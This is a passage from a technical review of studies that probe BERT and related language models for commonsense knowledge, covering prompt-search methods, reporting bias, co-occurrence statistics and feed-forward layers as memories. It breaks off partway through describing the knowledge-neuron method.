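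The core set has 1,131 questions. A larger set of 3,145 adds versions with an extra adjective that shouldn't change the answer. The table gives the share of questions for which the model ranked the right number first. It includes later results from *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which tested T5-11b, an 11-billion-parameter model also trained to restore hidden text.

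| Model | Core questions (%) | With added adjectives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 32.0 | 25.2 |
| BERT-large | 37.6 | 27.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 45.9 | 35.7 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 50.0 | 43.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 54.1 | 47.5 |
| T5-11b | 70.2 | 64.1 |
| T5-11b with generated statements | 79.2 | 72.5 |
| People without references | 89.7 | 88.3 |
| People with Wikipedia | 96.3 | 93.7 |

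BERT-large did far better than chance, which is about 8%, but it was wrong on most questions that people find easy, such as how many legs a bird has, which it answered with "four". When Lin and colleagues put 1,000 random words into "a [x] usually has [MASK] legs", BERT-large gave "four" an average probability of 39% and "two" 18%, so the template makes "four" more likely than "two" whatever the subject is. Small edits could also change its correct answers. Adding "round" before "wheels" changed one from "four" to "two".

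This is the best evidence that the answer key is only part of the problem. But BERT may not be equally weak on materials or uses. Different number words fit into the same sentences, so masked training may teach a model less about which number is right than about which material is. Some questions also require arithmetic, such as "I will be ten next year, as I am [MASK] now".

Fine-tuning on 10,492 other sentences with number words raised BERT-large's score by 12 points, but the model still got half the core questions wrong. T5-11b did much better without fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues raised its score further by having GPT-3 write relevant statements to put before each question. Their hand-written example for a question about penguins' wings was "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird."

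Some of the same errors appeared in later left-to-right models. In *Can Large Language Models put 2 and 2 together?*, Panas, Seth and Belle (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 how many of various parts a thing has, including parts it lacks. GPT-4 generally did better, but both had trouble when the answer was zero. For most parts, GPT-3.5 tended to answer one for a unicycle, two for a bicycle and three for a tricycle, whether or not the cycle had the part.

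## Do short template prompts hide knowledge that the model has?

NumerSense removes most doubts about the answer key, but "A bird usually has [MASK] legs" is still a very short sentence. BERT may have learned how many legs birds have and what butter is made of, but be unable to retrieve those facts from so few words.

A short template could fail for several reasons. It can leave the relation unclear. In *How to Query Language Models?*, Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021) give the example "Neuer plays for [MASK]", where the answer could be the goalkeeper Manuel Neuer's club or his country. A template can also leave the sense of a word open, as with "mouse". Short templates also look unlike BERT's training text, which came in passages of up to 512 tokens, while LAMA's ConceptNet sentences average 9.4 tokens.

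In *Inducing Relational Knowledge from BERT*, Bouraoui, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert (2020) found that short hand-written templates did poorly on a set of relations that included commonsense ones, such as where people find an object. They remark that BERT "tends to struggle with shorter sentences", but offer this as a possible interpretation of a preliminary comparison.

Length alone can't explain why BERT does worse on commonsense than on facts, because the T-REx sentences that LAMA uses to test facts are even shorter, at 7.6 tokens. Extra words don't always help. In one example from Bouraoui and colleagues, BERT-large completes "Recessions are caused by" with "inflation", but "Recessions are often caused by" with "stress".

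A prompt hides knowledge if the model has stored a fact but can't recall it on request. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of newer language models, distinguishes encoding a fact from knowing it. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, for example when given the whole source text up to the answer. It knows the fact only if it can answer however the question is phrased and in whichever direction the relation is asked about. The test for encoding can be too generous, because a long passage may let a model work out an answer that it never stored. Every attempt to find better prompts for BERT has the same problem.

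### Searching for better wording

Jiang and colleagues collected alternative templates in two ways. First, they searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words in between, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "[X] was born in [Y]". When the relation comes before both names, as in "The capital of France is Paris", they used grammatical analysis to find the relevant phrase. Second, they paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. They chose among the candidates by testing them on Wikidata facts that are not in LAMA.

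With one template per relation, the resulting collection, LPAQA, raised BERT-base's P@1 on T-REx from 31.1% to 34.1% and BERT-large's from 32.3% to 39.4%. Combining predictions from many templates raised the scores to 39.6% and 43.9%. Small changes in wording could be enough to correct an answer. For example, BERT completed "DirectX is developed by [MASK]" with "Intel", but "DirectX is created by [MASK]" with "Microsoft". Jiang and colleagues discarded candidates of more than ten words, so these gains came from better wording and not from long prompts.

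*AutoPrompt* drops the requirement that a prompt be a sentence. Its search starts with the subject, a row of five or seven [MASK] symbols, and the gap for the answer. At each step it tries to replace one of the symbols in the row with a real token. Running BERT on every token in the vocabulary would take too long, so the method first estimates which ones would help. If $e_w$ is the vector that BERT uses as input for token *w*, and *o* is the right answer, the shortlist is

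$$V_{\text{cand}} = \underset{w \in V}{\text{top-}k}\;\big[\, e_w^{\top}\, \nabla \log p(o \mid \text{prompt}) \,\big]$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input would make the right answers more probable. The method then runs BERT with each shortlisted token and keeps the best one.

The search produced "[X] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [Y]" for the position an athlete plays. Most of its words concern sport, though it isn't English. BERT-base's P@1 rose to 43.3% with seven tokens. On the relation between musicians and their genres, P@1 rose from 0.8% to 55.4%.

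Zhong and colleagues replaced the tokens with numbers. BERT-base turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers before processing it, and their method, OptiPrompt, adjusts such vectors directly. A prompt consists of the subject *s*, a few trainable vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ and the gap. BERT's own parameters stay fixed while training lowers the loss

$$L_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D_r} \log p(o \mid s, v_1, \dots, v_m)$$

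over a set $D_r$ of about 800 facts for relation *r*. The vectors start either from random values or from the words of LAMA's own template. The table gives BERT-base's P@1 in percent, as Zhong and colleagues measured it:

| Prompt | T-REx, all | One-to-one | N-to-1 | N-to-M | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, no model | 22.0 | 1.8 | 23.9 | 22.0 | 23.8 |
| LAMA template | 31.1 | 68.0 | 32.4 | 24.7 | 21.8 |
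| LPAQA, one template | 34.1 | 65.0 | 35.9 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| AutoPrompt, 5 tokens | 42.2 | 58.0 | 46.5 | 34.0 | 31.3 |
| OptiPrompt, 5 vectors | 47.6 | 49.6 | 53.1 | 39.4 | 37.5 |
| OptiPrompt, 10 vectors | 48.1 | 60.7 | 53.2 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| OptiPrompt, from LAMA template | 48.6 | 59.6 | 54.1 | 40.1 | 38.4 |

The capital relations are an exception, because every automatic method did worse on them than LAMA's plain templates. Zhong and colleagues suspect that very few prompts work well for these relations and that the automatic searches have trouble finding them.

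### Did the prompts learn the answers?

OptiPrompt retrieves over 50% more facts than LAMA's templates, but BERT may not have stored them all. The training and test facts don't overlap, but they follow the same patterns. Always giving the most common training answer for each relation would score 17.3% on T-REx, and a naive Bayes classifier that Zhong and colleagues trained on the words in subjects' names scored 24.6%. A trained prompt could learn the same patterns, for example by making BERT more likely to answer "French" to any question about a native language.

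*AutoPrompt* tried to prevent this by barring proper nouns and training answers from the prompt. It still found that its prompts often just made the most common answer more likely when the training data were unbalanced. OptiPrompt's vectors aren't tied to words, so such a ban can't restrict them.

To test how much a prompt can learn, Zhong and colleagues removed the knowledge from BERT and ran the searches again. In one control they gave every parameter a random value, so the network had learned nothing from text and any right answer must come from the facts used to train the prompt. But a fully random network is hard to control with a prompt, so this test might underestimate what a prompt can learn. They therefore ran another control that randomised only BERT's input vectors. They also trained all the parameters of a randomised BERT on the same facts, to better estimate how many test answers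 can be predicted from the training facts.

AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both found prompts that produced some right answers even when the input vectors were random. A good search could even get a fair number of right answers from a network whose parameters were all random, partly by favouring common answers and partly by linking words in the subject's name to particular answers.

Zhong and colleagues then split the test into easy facts, which the random controls could predict, and hard facts, which they could not. OptiPrompt beat the earlier methods on both. They conclude that OptiPrompt is better both at learning from the training facts and at bringing out what BERT has stored, so learning from the training facts explains only part of the improvement.

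BERT may be guessing even some of the hard facts. Unlike a random network, it has learned that Jean is a French name, so a prompt that merely tells it to answer with a language could produce a right answer that no random control would give. On LAMA-UHN, which excludes many revealing names, OptiPrompt still gained 16.6 points over LAMA's templates. Names therefore can't explain most of its advantage, though common answers could still explain part of it.

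The results for capitals also fit the objection. The training facts contain almost no information about which city belongs to which other country, and the trained prompts lowered the score on these relations. This is weak evidence because it rests on two relations, one of which had only 310 training facts for AutoPrompt. But it is not obvious why a method that only improved retrieval would lower the score on the facts that BERT recalls best.

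### Solved examples and passages

A tester can also keep the template and put text in front of it. Adolphs and colleagues used solved examples of the same relation, as in "Ronaldo plays for Portugal. Neuer plays for [MASK]". They chose the examples at random or picked subjects that BERT-base represents similarly to the one in the question. These are their P@1 scores in percent:

| Model and source | No examples | 3 random | 10 random | 10 close |
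|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, T-REx | 32.5 | 37.3 | 42.1 | 44.8 |
| BERT-large, Google-RE | 10.5 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| BERT-base, ConceptNet | 15.9 | 15.2 | 16.2 | 17.1 |
| BERT-large, ConceptNet | 19.5 | 19.6 | 21.2 | 22.0 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge, ConceptNet | 21.2 | – | – | 26.5 |

On T-REx, examples helped most where the template was faulty or vague. "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion" calls for an adjective such as "Christian", but LAMA's answer is "Christianity". Five examples raised BERT-large's score on this relation by 70 points. On "[X] is the capital of [Y]", which needs no clarification, they lowered the score by 8.6 points. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that examples mostly show BERT what type of answer to give.

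For "Rodmarton is a [MASK]", about an English village, BERT-large's first choice was "farmer", at 3.9%. With "Nantmor is a village" in front, it gave "village" a probability of 75.5%. Adolphs and colleagues take this case as proof that BERT already had the knowledge, but the added example contains the answer, and BERT readily repeats words from its context. An example about an airport provides better evidence. With that in front instead, BERT-large ranked "town" first (16.9%) and "village" second (14.7%), although the ending of "Rodmarton" may have helped.

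On Google-RE, the examples did harm. Adolphs and colleagues suspect that BERT guesses birthplaces from people's names and that the examples disturb the guess.

Adding ten close examples to the prompt raised BERT-large's score on ConceptNet by only 2.5 points, while lengthening the average input from 9.4 tokens to 104.5. One likely reason for the small gain is that LAMA's volunteer-written ConceptNet sentences already suit their answers. Examples may also reveal less about a commonsense relation, since the uses of things, for instance, vary more than languages do.

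Adolphs and colleagues found a clearer benefit in a text game about tidying a house. They used ALBERT-xxlarge's probabilities to decide where a program should put stray objects, such as dirty dishes. The program's score rose with the number of examples and levelled off after 10 to 15. But the game is easier than an open cloze question because it lists the available places.

Adding a passage to the prompt raises scores further. In their 2020 study, Petroni and colleagues added Wikipedia text to the questions from Google-RE, T-REx and SQuAD. BERT-large's average P@1 rose from 30.5% to 42.8% with a paragraph found by DrQA's search component, and to 63.6% with the snippet that LAMA supplies for each fact.

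Most of the improvement from adding retrieved paragraphs to the prompt comes from answer leakage, where the paragraph contains the answer. On T-REx, paragraphs that didn't contain the answer changed 3.2% of BERT-large's answers from wrong to right and 3.9% from right to wrong. We would expect this if the model lacked the facts, rather than having them but needing more context to recall them.

### Better prompts for commonsense triples

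LPAQA, AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt all used Wikidata facts, so their gains say little about ConceptNet. Kwon and colleagues considered these methods for their 2022 test but wanted grammatical sentences, and a procedure that would also work for GPT-3, whose parameters are not public. They settled on choosing the most natural sentence for each triple, and compared the chosen sentences with the average of all the candidates. These are the macro averages in percent:

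| Model | Sentences | hits@1 | hits@10 | hits@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | average of candidates | 4.49 | 13.88 | 30.94 |
| BERT-base | most natural | 6.33 | 18.19 | 37.39 |
| BERT-large | average of candidates | 5.27 | 15.15 | 32.64 |
| BERT-large | most natural | 7.35 | 20.04 | 39.63 |

BERT-large found about a third more of the listed answers in its top ten, without any training on the answers. This is the most direct evidence that poor templates hide some commonsense knowledge. But the baseline is low, because the candidates include ungrammatical sentences and templates that reverse the relation. One carefully written template for each relation might have worked as well.

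Kwon and colleagues also seem to have judged the sentences with the right answer filled in. If so, they picked the wording in which that answer sounds best, which can give small clues, such as "an" before a word that begins with a vowel. Even so, four-fifths of the listed answers were outside BERT-large's top ten.

BERT can score much higher with sentences of the same length. Kwon and colleagues divided the triples at random into three parts, fine-tuned BERT on one part and tested it on another. BERT-large's hits@10 rose from 19.3% to 55.9%, and its hits@1 from 7.2% to 32.4%. A short sentence therefore doesn't stop BERT from producing the listed answer. But Zhong and colleagues' objection applies even more strongly here, because fine-tuning changed all of BERT's parameters and used roughly 180,000 triples. Without a randomised control, we can't tell how much of the gain came from recalling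 knowledge BERT already had.

Loureiro and Jorge tested a different remedy by putting the subject's dictionary definition in front of the sentence. They also compared ordinary words with vectors that each represent a single word sense. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, multiplied here by 100. A model that always ranked the right answer second would score 50.

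| Subject in the prompt | WordNet | Wikidata | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 19.7 | 17.3 | 16.5 |
| Sense vector | 26.5 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| Ordinary word, with definition | 36.7 | 27.1 | 22.3 |
| Sense vector, with definition | 38.8 | 26.8 | 22.6 |

Marking the subject's sense without adding a definition raised the ConceptNet score by only 1.2 points, so ambiguous subjects seem to cause few of the errors. But BERT was not trained on the vectors used to mark the sense, so it may not make full use of them.

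Definitions helped more, but they lengthen the prompt, settle the word's sense and supply information all at once. WordNet defines the animal sense of "mouse" as "any of numerous small rodents", which almost answers the question of what kind of thing a mouse is. This probably explains why definitions helped most on WordNet's own relations, many of which concern categories. A definition is less likely to mention where people keep a thing or what it makes them want to do.

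Bouraoui and colleagues took longer sentences from real text. Starting from known pairs of words, they searched Wikipedia for sentences of up to 100 words that contained both members of a pair. They swapped in the other pairs and kept the sentences in which BERT was best at restoring a missing word. Then they fine-tuned BERT-large to judge whether a new pair made such a sentence true. The results depend on recognising a pair, not naming an answer, and each true pair in the test came with five false ones. The table compares F1 scores in percent:

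| Relation | Hand-written template | One template | Mined templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | * is the capital of * | 51.4 | 89.5 |
| Currency | * is the currency of * | 46.2 | 93.6 |
| Item and location | * is found in the * | 28.6 | 54.2 |
| Concealment | * is used to conceal * | 25.7 | 52.7 |

Some mined templates are strange, such as "The cost of vertebroplasty in * as of 2010 was 2,500 *" for currency. It doesn't mention that a country uses a currency, but it sounds natural only with the country's currency in the second blank.

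Scores for the two commonsense relations were roughly twice as high with the mined method, possibly because short templates hide knowledge. But the mined method uses 100 templates instead of one, and their wording and length also differ, so the increase can't be attributed to length alone. Bouraoui and colleagues caution that the scores are not strictly comparable.

The mined templates show that BERT holds some commonsense information that fixed word vectors lack. BERT did better on item and location, where a method based on such vectors scored 28.1%. It was barely ahead on the colours of things, with 76.5% against 75.6%. BERT had answered "yellow" to the plain prompt "The color of the carrot is", so a bad prompt did hide some knowledge of colour, but simpler models also capture that knowledge.

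Better prompts thus recover a modest part of the missing commonsense answers, but they don't close the gap with factual ones. BERT-large scored 13.0 points lower on ConceptNet than on T-REx without examples, and 22.8 points lower with ten close examples. The comparison somewhat favors T-REx, because the ConceptNet sentences had fewer faults to repair. A trained prompt might improve the ConceptNet score more, but the gain would need the same controls.

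### Has length been tested by itself?

None of these experiments lengthened a ConceptNet sentence while keeping its information the same. The closest tests varied prompt length on factual relations. AutoPrompt scored 42.9% with five tokens and 43.3% with seven, and doubling OptiPrompt's vectors from five to ten raised its score by half a percentage point. The longer prompts were still very short and were optimized separately for each length, so we can infer little from these results about passages.

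Petroni and colleagues added Wikipedia text about a different subject to the prompts. A question about one person's birthplace, for example, might come with a snippet about where someone else was born. BERT-large's average score fell from 30.5% to 30.0%, so a longer input did not by itself improve recall.

BERT was originally also trained to predict whether one piece of text follows another, which complicates that result. When Petroni and colleagues applied this prediction to their inputs, BERT classified only 10% to 14% of the unrelated snippets as belonging with the question, compared with about 90% of the retrieved paragraphs. They suggest that BERT learned to ignore text that doesn't belong. When they left out the marker that separates the snippet from the question, the score fell by 12.4 points. An unrelated snippet may therefore be a poor substitute for the coherent passages that BERT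 trained on.

They also used a left-to-right model to generate five sentences in response to each question. BERT classified more than 95% of these texts as belonging with the question, yet its average score fell to 29.0%. This is evidence against the idea that BERT mainly needs more natural context, although some of the generated sentences were false and may have led it to wrong answers.

A fair test for commonsense would surround "Butter is made of [MASK]" with a coherent passage about, for example, someone making breakfast. The tester would need versions of several lengths, none of which named milk or any other material. If "milk" rose in the ranking as the passage grew, prompt length would be part of the explanation.

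## Does the model miss what people rarely write down?

A better prompt can only bring out what a model has learned, and its training text may rarely mention a commonsense fact. Writers rarely tell readers that birds have two legs, because readers already know it. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) gave the name "reporting bias" to this gap between how common something is in the world and how often people write about it.

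### What writers leave out

Gordon and Van Durme took their counts from about a trillion words of web text:

| Phrase | Count | Phrase | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | breathed | 725,034 |
| was late | 368,922 | was on time | 23,997 |
| won the race | 66,011 | lost the race | 10,430 |
| plane crash or accident | 603,933 | motorcycle crash or accident | 269,158 |
| his, her, my or your eye(s) | 18,455,030 | his, her, my or your spleen | 47,216 |

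The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006. Most races have more losers than winners, and nearly everyone has a spleen.

Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for these distortions. One is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, by which speakers give as much information as the listener needs and no more, so they mention that a pencil is blue but rarely that it is yellow. The other is that some events, such as murder, interest people no matter how rarely they happen.

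The bias also varies by genre, which matters for BERT because about three-quarters of its training words came from Wikipedia. An encyclopedia article on butter states what butter is made of but is less likely to mention how it feels. Consistent with this, *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) cites a finding that BERT and RoBERTa did better on encyclopedic and functional properties, such as a bear being an animal, than on perceptual ones.

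Text can also convey a fact without stating it. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "The tree had no branches" implies that trees usually have some. *Modelling Commonsense Properties using Pre-Trained Bi-Encoders* (Gajbhiye, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2022) points to category names such as "potassium rich food", which both classify a banana and describe it. A masked model could learn from all of these, so it may know facts that are rarely stated outright.

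### Actions and colours

Shwartz and Choi used published American statistics to estimate how often people do various things in a lifetime, and compared these estimates with the models' predictions for templates such as "The person is [MASK]". BERT-large's top two verbs for that sentence were "killed" (7.5%) and "married" (6.6%). The KL divergence from the estimates, which is 0 for a perfect match, was 2.94 for counts from web text, 3.08 for RoBERTa-large and 3.77 for BERT-large. The models were more accurate than the text on some common actions, such as eating and blinking, but exaggerated rare ones, such as dying, even more than the text did.

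This is weak evidence about what BERT has learned about human life. A word's probability in a template reflects how likely the word is to be written there, not how often the thing it describes happens. "The person is breathing" is odd to write unless someone had doubted it, so a model that predicts text well should rank "breathing" low.

Colours make a better test because people can supply the answer. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked crowdworkers how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours. In Google's digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". A colour word preceded 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, compared with 20.3% for objects that can be any colour, such as shirts.

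Paik and colleagues tested RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2, and found that the models' colours matched the text more closely than they matched people's judgments. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test on larger models. The table shows how often each source put the most typical colour first, in percent:

| Source of the answer | Parameters | All objects | Objects with one typical colour |
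|---|---|---|---|
| Counts from Google's books | – | 36.3 | 43.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | 335 million | 37.6 | 42.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 36.1 | 40.4 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | 50.9 | – |
| GPT-3, with five examples | 175 billion | 63.1 | 82.3 |
| PaLM, with five examples | 540 billion | 64.9 | 80.8 |

Paik and colleagues gave RoBERTa and GPT-2 an advantage by keeping the best of ten templates for each object, but RoBERTa still did no better than simply counting adjacent words. Given the prompt "It is commonly known that most bananas have the color", it ranked "green" first.

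GPT-3 and PaLM also learned from text, but they gave the right colour about twice as often as the counts did. Text must therefore contain more information about colour than counts of adjacent words capture. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may make better use of longer passages, or may have learned that "most" signals a typical colour. Reporting bias seems to make these facts harder, though not impossible, to learn. But the training texts differ between model families, so size may not explain the whole improvement.

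People who depend on language for such facts have similar difficulty. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research on blind people, whose beliefs about animals' colours reflect the inadequate information in what sighted people say. Paik and colleagues found that training on images as well as text reduced the models' errors but did not eliminate them.

A model might also fill the gaps by generalising from similar things. Earlier researchers reported that BERT, after fine-tuning, beat people at judging everyday properties. Gajbhiye and colleagues object that the training data listed apples, bananas, oranges and pears as eaten in summer, and the test question was whether peaches are too. A model could answer from the similarity between peaches and the other fruits. Performance dropped sharply when the test used properties absent from the training data.

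### Counting words that occur together

If reporting bias is the cause, BERT should do worst on the ConceptNet triples that its training text expresses least often. Nobody can count those expressions directly, because people can word a relation in so many ways. In their 2022 study, Kwon and colleagues therefore borrowed an assumption from relation extraction that if many sentences contain both the subject and the object of a triple, some of them probably express the relation.

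They counted these sentences in BERT's training text, and many triples had low counts. Among triples whose words occurred together at least once, BERT-large was more likely to rank the listed answer among its top 100 words when the joint count was higher. The first version of ALBERT, which was trained on the same text, showed the same pattern.

Some pairs with a joint count below ten still succeeded. To find out why, Kwon and colleagues also sorted the triples by how often the subject occurred. At the same joint count, success tended to fall as the subject became more common. This points to the conditional probability of the object given the subject. If $n(s,o)$ is the number of sentences containing both words and $n(s)$ the number containing the subject, an estimate is

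$$p(o \mid s) \approx \frac{n(s,o)}{n(s)}$$

An example with invented counts shows the difference:

| Subject | Other word | Sentences with both | Sentences with subject | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ghee | butter | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| butter | milk | 200 | 20,000 | 1% |
| butter | bread | 3,000 | 20,000 | 15% |

"Butter" appears with "milk" in 200 sentences and with "ghee" in another 200. But "ghee" is a strong clue to "butter", while a model that often sees "butter" without "milk" learns to expect other words near it. Only 1% of the sentences with "butter" also contain "milk". Doubling the training text with more of the same would double every count and leave that share unchanged. Adding 1,000 sentences that all mention both words would raise it to about 5.7%. Kwon and colleagues similarly argue that larger datasets mostly repeat pairs that are already common.

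However, the estimate leaves out the relation, so it would favour "bread" whether the question was what butter is made of or what people eat with it. It also can't explain why BERT-base answered "wood", which presumably seldom occurs near "butter", but it may explain why the preference for "milk" was too weak to outweigh the template's bias towards common materials.

The counts are also an imperfect proxy for how often text states a relation. "Car" and "wheel" can appear in a sentence that doesn't state that one is part of the other, and a sentence about butter may use only the pronoun "it". Common subjects also tend to have more senses and more true answers than rare ones. Kwon and colleagues held the subject's frequency constant but not the object's, although LAMA's scores were also slightly higher for common objects. Their result is a correlation that fits how masked training works, but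 other causes could contribute to it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Alleviating the Knowledge-Language Inconsistency*, measured how unlike ordinary writing a triple is. They turn (whale, AtLocation, ocean) into a simple sentence and record how highly GPT-2 ranks each token of the object. For an object with *k* tokens $t_1, \dots, t_k$, subject *h* and relation *r*, the triple's depth is the average rank:

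$$\text{depth} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{rank}(t_i \mid h, r, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

About 65% of 10,000 random ConceptNet triples had a depth above 2,000. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa to tell true triples from false ones, performance dropped markedly at around that depth. But a deep triple may be a common fact in clumsy wording, since people do write sentences like "Whales live in all the world's oceans". The measure is also partly circular, because it uses one language model's difficulty to predict another's. Human ratings of 600 triples correlated with the measure at 0.67, which gives it some independent support.

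### Changing the training text

Newer studies count mentions in the training text more carefully or alter the text itself, though they use left-to-right models and facts about named things. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and other entities in English Wikipedia, including mentions such as "the team" and "his hometown", and trained models of up to a billion parameters on that text. The number of passages that mention both subject and answer predicted correct answers better than the count for either one or the number of views their Wikipedia pages get.

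How often a fact appeared did not alone determine whether the model knew it. As training went on, the billion-parameter model learned some facts that had appeared only one to ten times in the preceding stretch of text and forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times. Among frequent facts, those it answered correctly had a higher share of passages that named both entities explicitly. Gottesman and colleagues suggest replacing indirect mentions with names to test whether explicit naming contributes to correct answers.

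Oji and colleagues did manipulate the training text in their 2026 study. They took an English model, continued its training on Persian text and removed sentences about their 500 test facts from that text. The table shows how often each version picked the right answer in Persian from five similar candidates:

| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% |
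| Complete | – | 46.6% |
| Without random sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| Without sentences containing both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence containing the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those containing the subject | 8.09% | 28.0% |

Removing the sentences that contained both subject and object, 0.61% of the text, lowered the score by 6.6 points, while removing almost 8% of the text at random did not lower it. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation would be that such sentences help a model learn a fact. But removing every mention of the subject lowered the score by 14.2 points, so more than half of that loss came from sentences without the object. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model also connects a subject and object in neighbouring sentences. If so, counts within single sentences, like those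 of Kwon and colleagues, leave out part of what a model learns from.

The neutral sentences included the subject's name but no facts about it. A model trained on them scored 4.4 points lower than one that never saw the name in Persian, a difference of 22 facts. The conditional-probability account would predict this, because the subject became more common without its object. Oji and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may have formed a shallow Persian representation of the name, or the repetitive sentences may have harmed its training.

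The experiment doesn't show that the same holds for butter and milk in a masked model. Removing every sentence about butter would also remove much else about food, and the model might still infer the answer from sentences about cream and cheese. A more direct test would be to train two copies of BERT on texts that differ only in how often they state a chosen set of commonsense triples.

### Supplying the missing fact

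Kwon and colleagues tried an easier remedy, adding the missing knowledge to the text at test time. They used models fine-tuned for reading comprehension, the task of finding the answer to a question in a passage. In 2019 they collected questions that shared few words with their passages and that BERT-base, BERT-large and an older network had all got wrong. They judged that 57 of a sample of 100 required commonsense knowledge.

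When Kwon and colleagues rewrote these hardest questions by hand to include the required knowledge, BERT-large answered 56% of them correctly. They describe no control that reworded the questions without adding knowledge. BERT-large had initially failed every question, so any rewording could raise its score but not lower it. They also classed a quarter of the questions as containing typing errors, which the rewriting may have helped BERT get past. An automatic system that fed ConceptNet triples into the network answered only 12 of the 100 questions.

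The 2022 test was more controlled. Kwon and colleagues selected questions that were worded differently from the passage and for which ConceptNet had a relevant triple. They then added the triple to the question without retraining the model. For example, one passage said that a judge had increased someone's sentence, and the question became "Why would one want to give more punishment, which is related to sentence?"

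They used 244 questions from SQuAD and 104 from ReCoRD, a set of news passages that calls for more commonsense reasoning. They report that failed questions improved significantly, while performance on questions the models had already answered fell slightly. Those percentages have different bases, however, because the models had answered most of the questions correctly to begin with. Converted into numbers of questions, the exact-match results are:

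| Model | SQuAD, wrong to right | SQuAD, right to wrong | ReCoRD, wrong to right | ReCoRD, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 9 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, version 1 | 12 | 23 | 4 | 2 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, version 2 | 10 | 25 | 2 | 1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 9 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

On SQuAD, every model lost more correct answers than it gained. The added clauses may have made it harder for the models to read questions they could already answer, so the triples would help overall only if a system could detect when they were needed.

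The corrected answers show that masked models can use a commonsense fact when the text supplies it, but not that the original error occurred because the model lacked the fact. Linking "punishment" to "sentence" also cues the relevant words in the passage. Testing an equally long clause that repeats a word from the passage but states no true relation would help separate these two explanations.

It is also unclear how much a lack of commonsense knowledge limited these models' reading comprehension. On SQuAD, questions that required such knowledge made up 49% of BERT-large's errors and 23% of its correct answers. On ReCoRD, they made up a smaller share of the errors (72%) than of the correct answers (89%).

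## Where in the network is a recalled fact held?

BERT stores what it learns from its training text in its parameters. When it completes "The capital of Ireland is [MASK]" with "Dublin", some of those parameters must make "Dublin" more likely than other cities, and researchers have tried to find them. Their location could show what BERT has stored. If all facts about capitals depended on the same few parameters, BERT would seem to hold the relation itself and not just a list of separate country-capital pairs.

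### Feed-forward layers as memories

Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which lets a position in the text take in information from other positions, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each position separately. The feed-forward parts contain about two-thirds of the parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argue that they work like a memory. If *x* is the vector at one position, the feed-forward part compares it with a set of stored vectors $k_i$, called keys. Each key has a partner $v_i$, called its value, and the output is

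$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The product $x \cdot k_i$ is large when *x* resembles the key. The function *f* turns negative products into zero or nearly zero, so mainly matching keys contribute. If *x* matches one key with a strength of 2 and no others, the output is twice that key's value. The network adds this output to *x* and passes the sum on, so a value that points towards "Dublin" makes "Dublin" a more probable answer. Each term $f(x \cdot k_i)$ is the activation of one neuron, and BERT-base has 3,072 of them in each of its 12 layers.

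Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer left-to-right model. For each of 160 random keys, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to wording, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics. One key in layer 10 responded to text about something being part of a group, such as "He was also a part of the Indian delegation".

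The evidence about values is weaker. Geva and colleagues checked whether a value's top-scoring word matched the next word in the text that most activated its key. In the upper layers it did up to 3.5% of the time, far above chance but still rare. A typical input also activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the top-scoring word of the layer's combined output was not the top-scoring word of any single value. Even if these layers are memories, a fact need not have its own entry. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the same formula, and describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it.

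### Finding the neurons for a fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched BERT-base for the neurons behind particular facts. They took 27,738 facts from 34 relations in ParaRel, the set of paraphrased templates, and examined the neurons at the masked position. Their method has four steps:

1. Put the subject into every template for the relation and hide the object.
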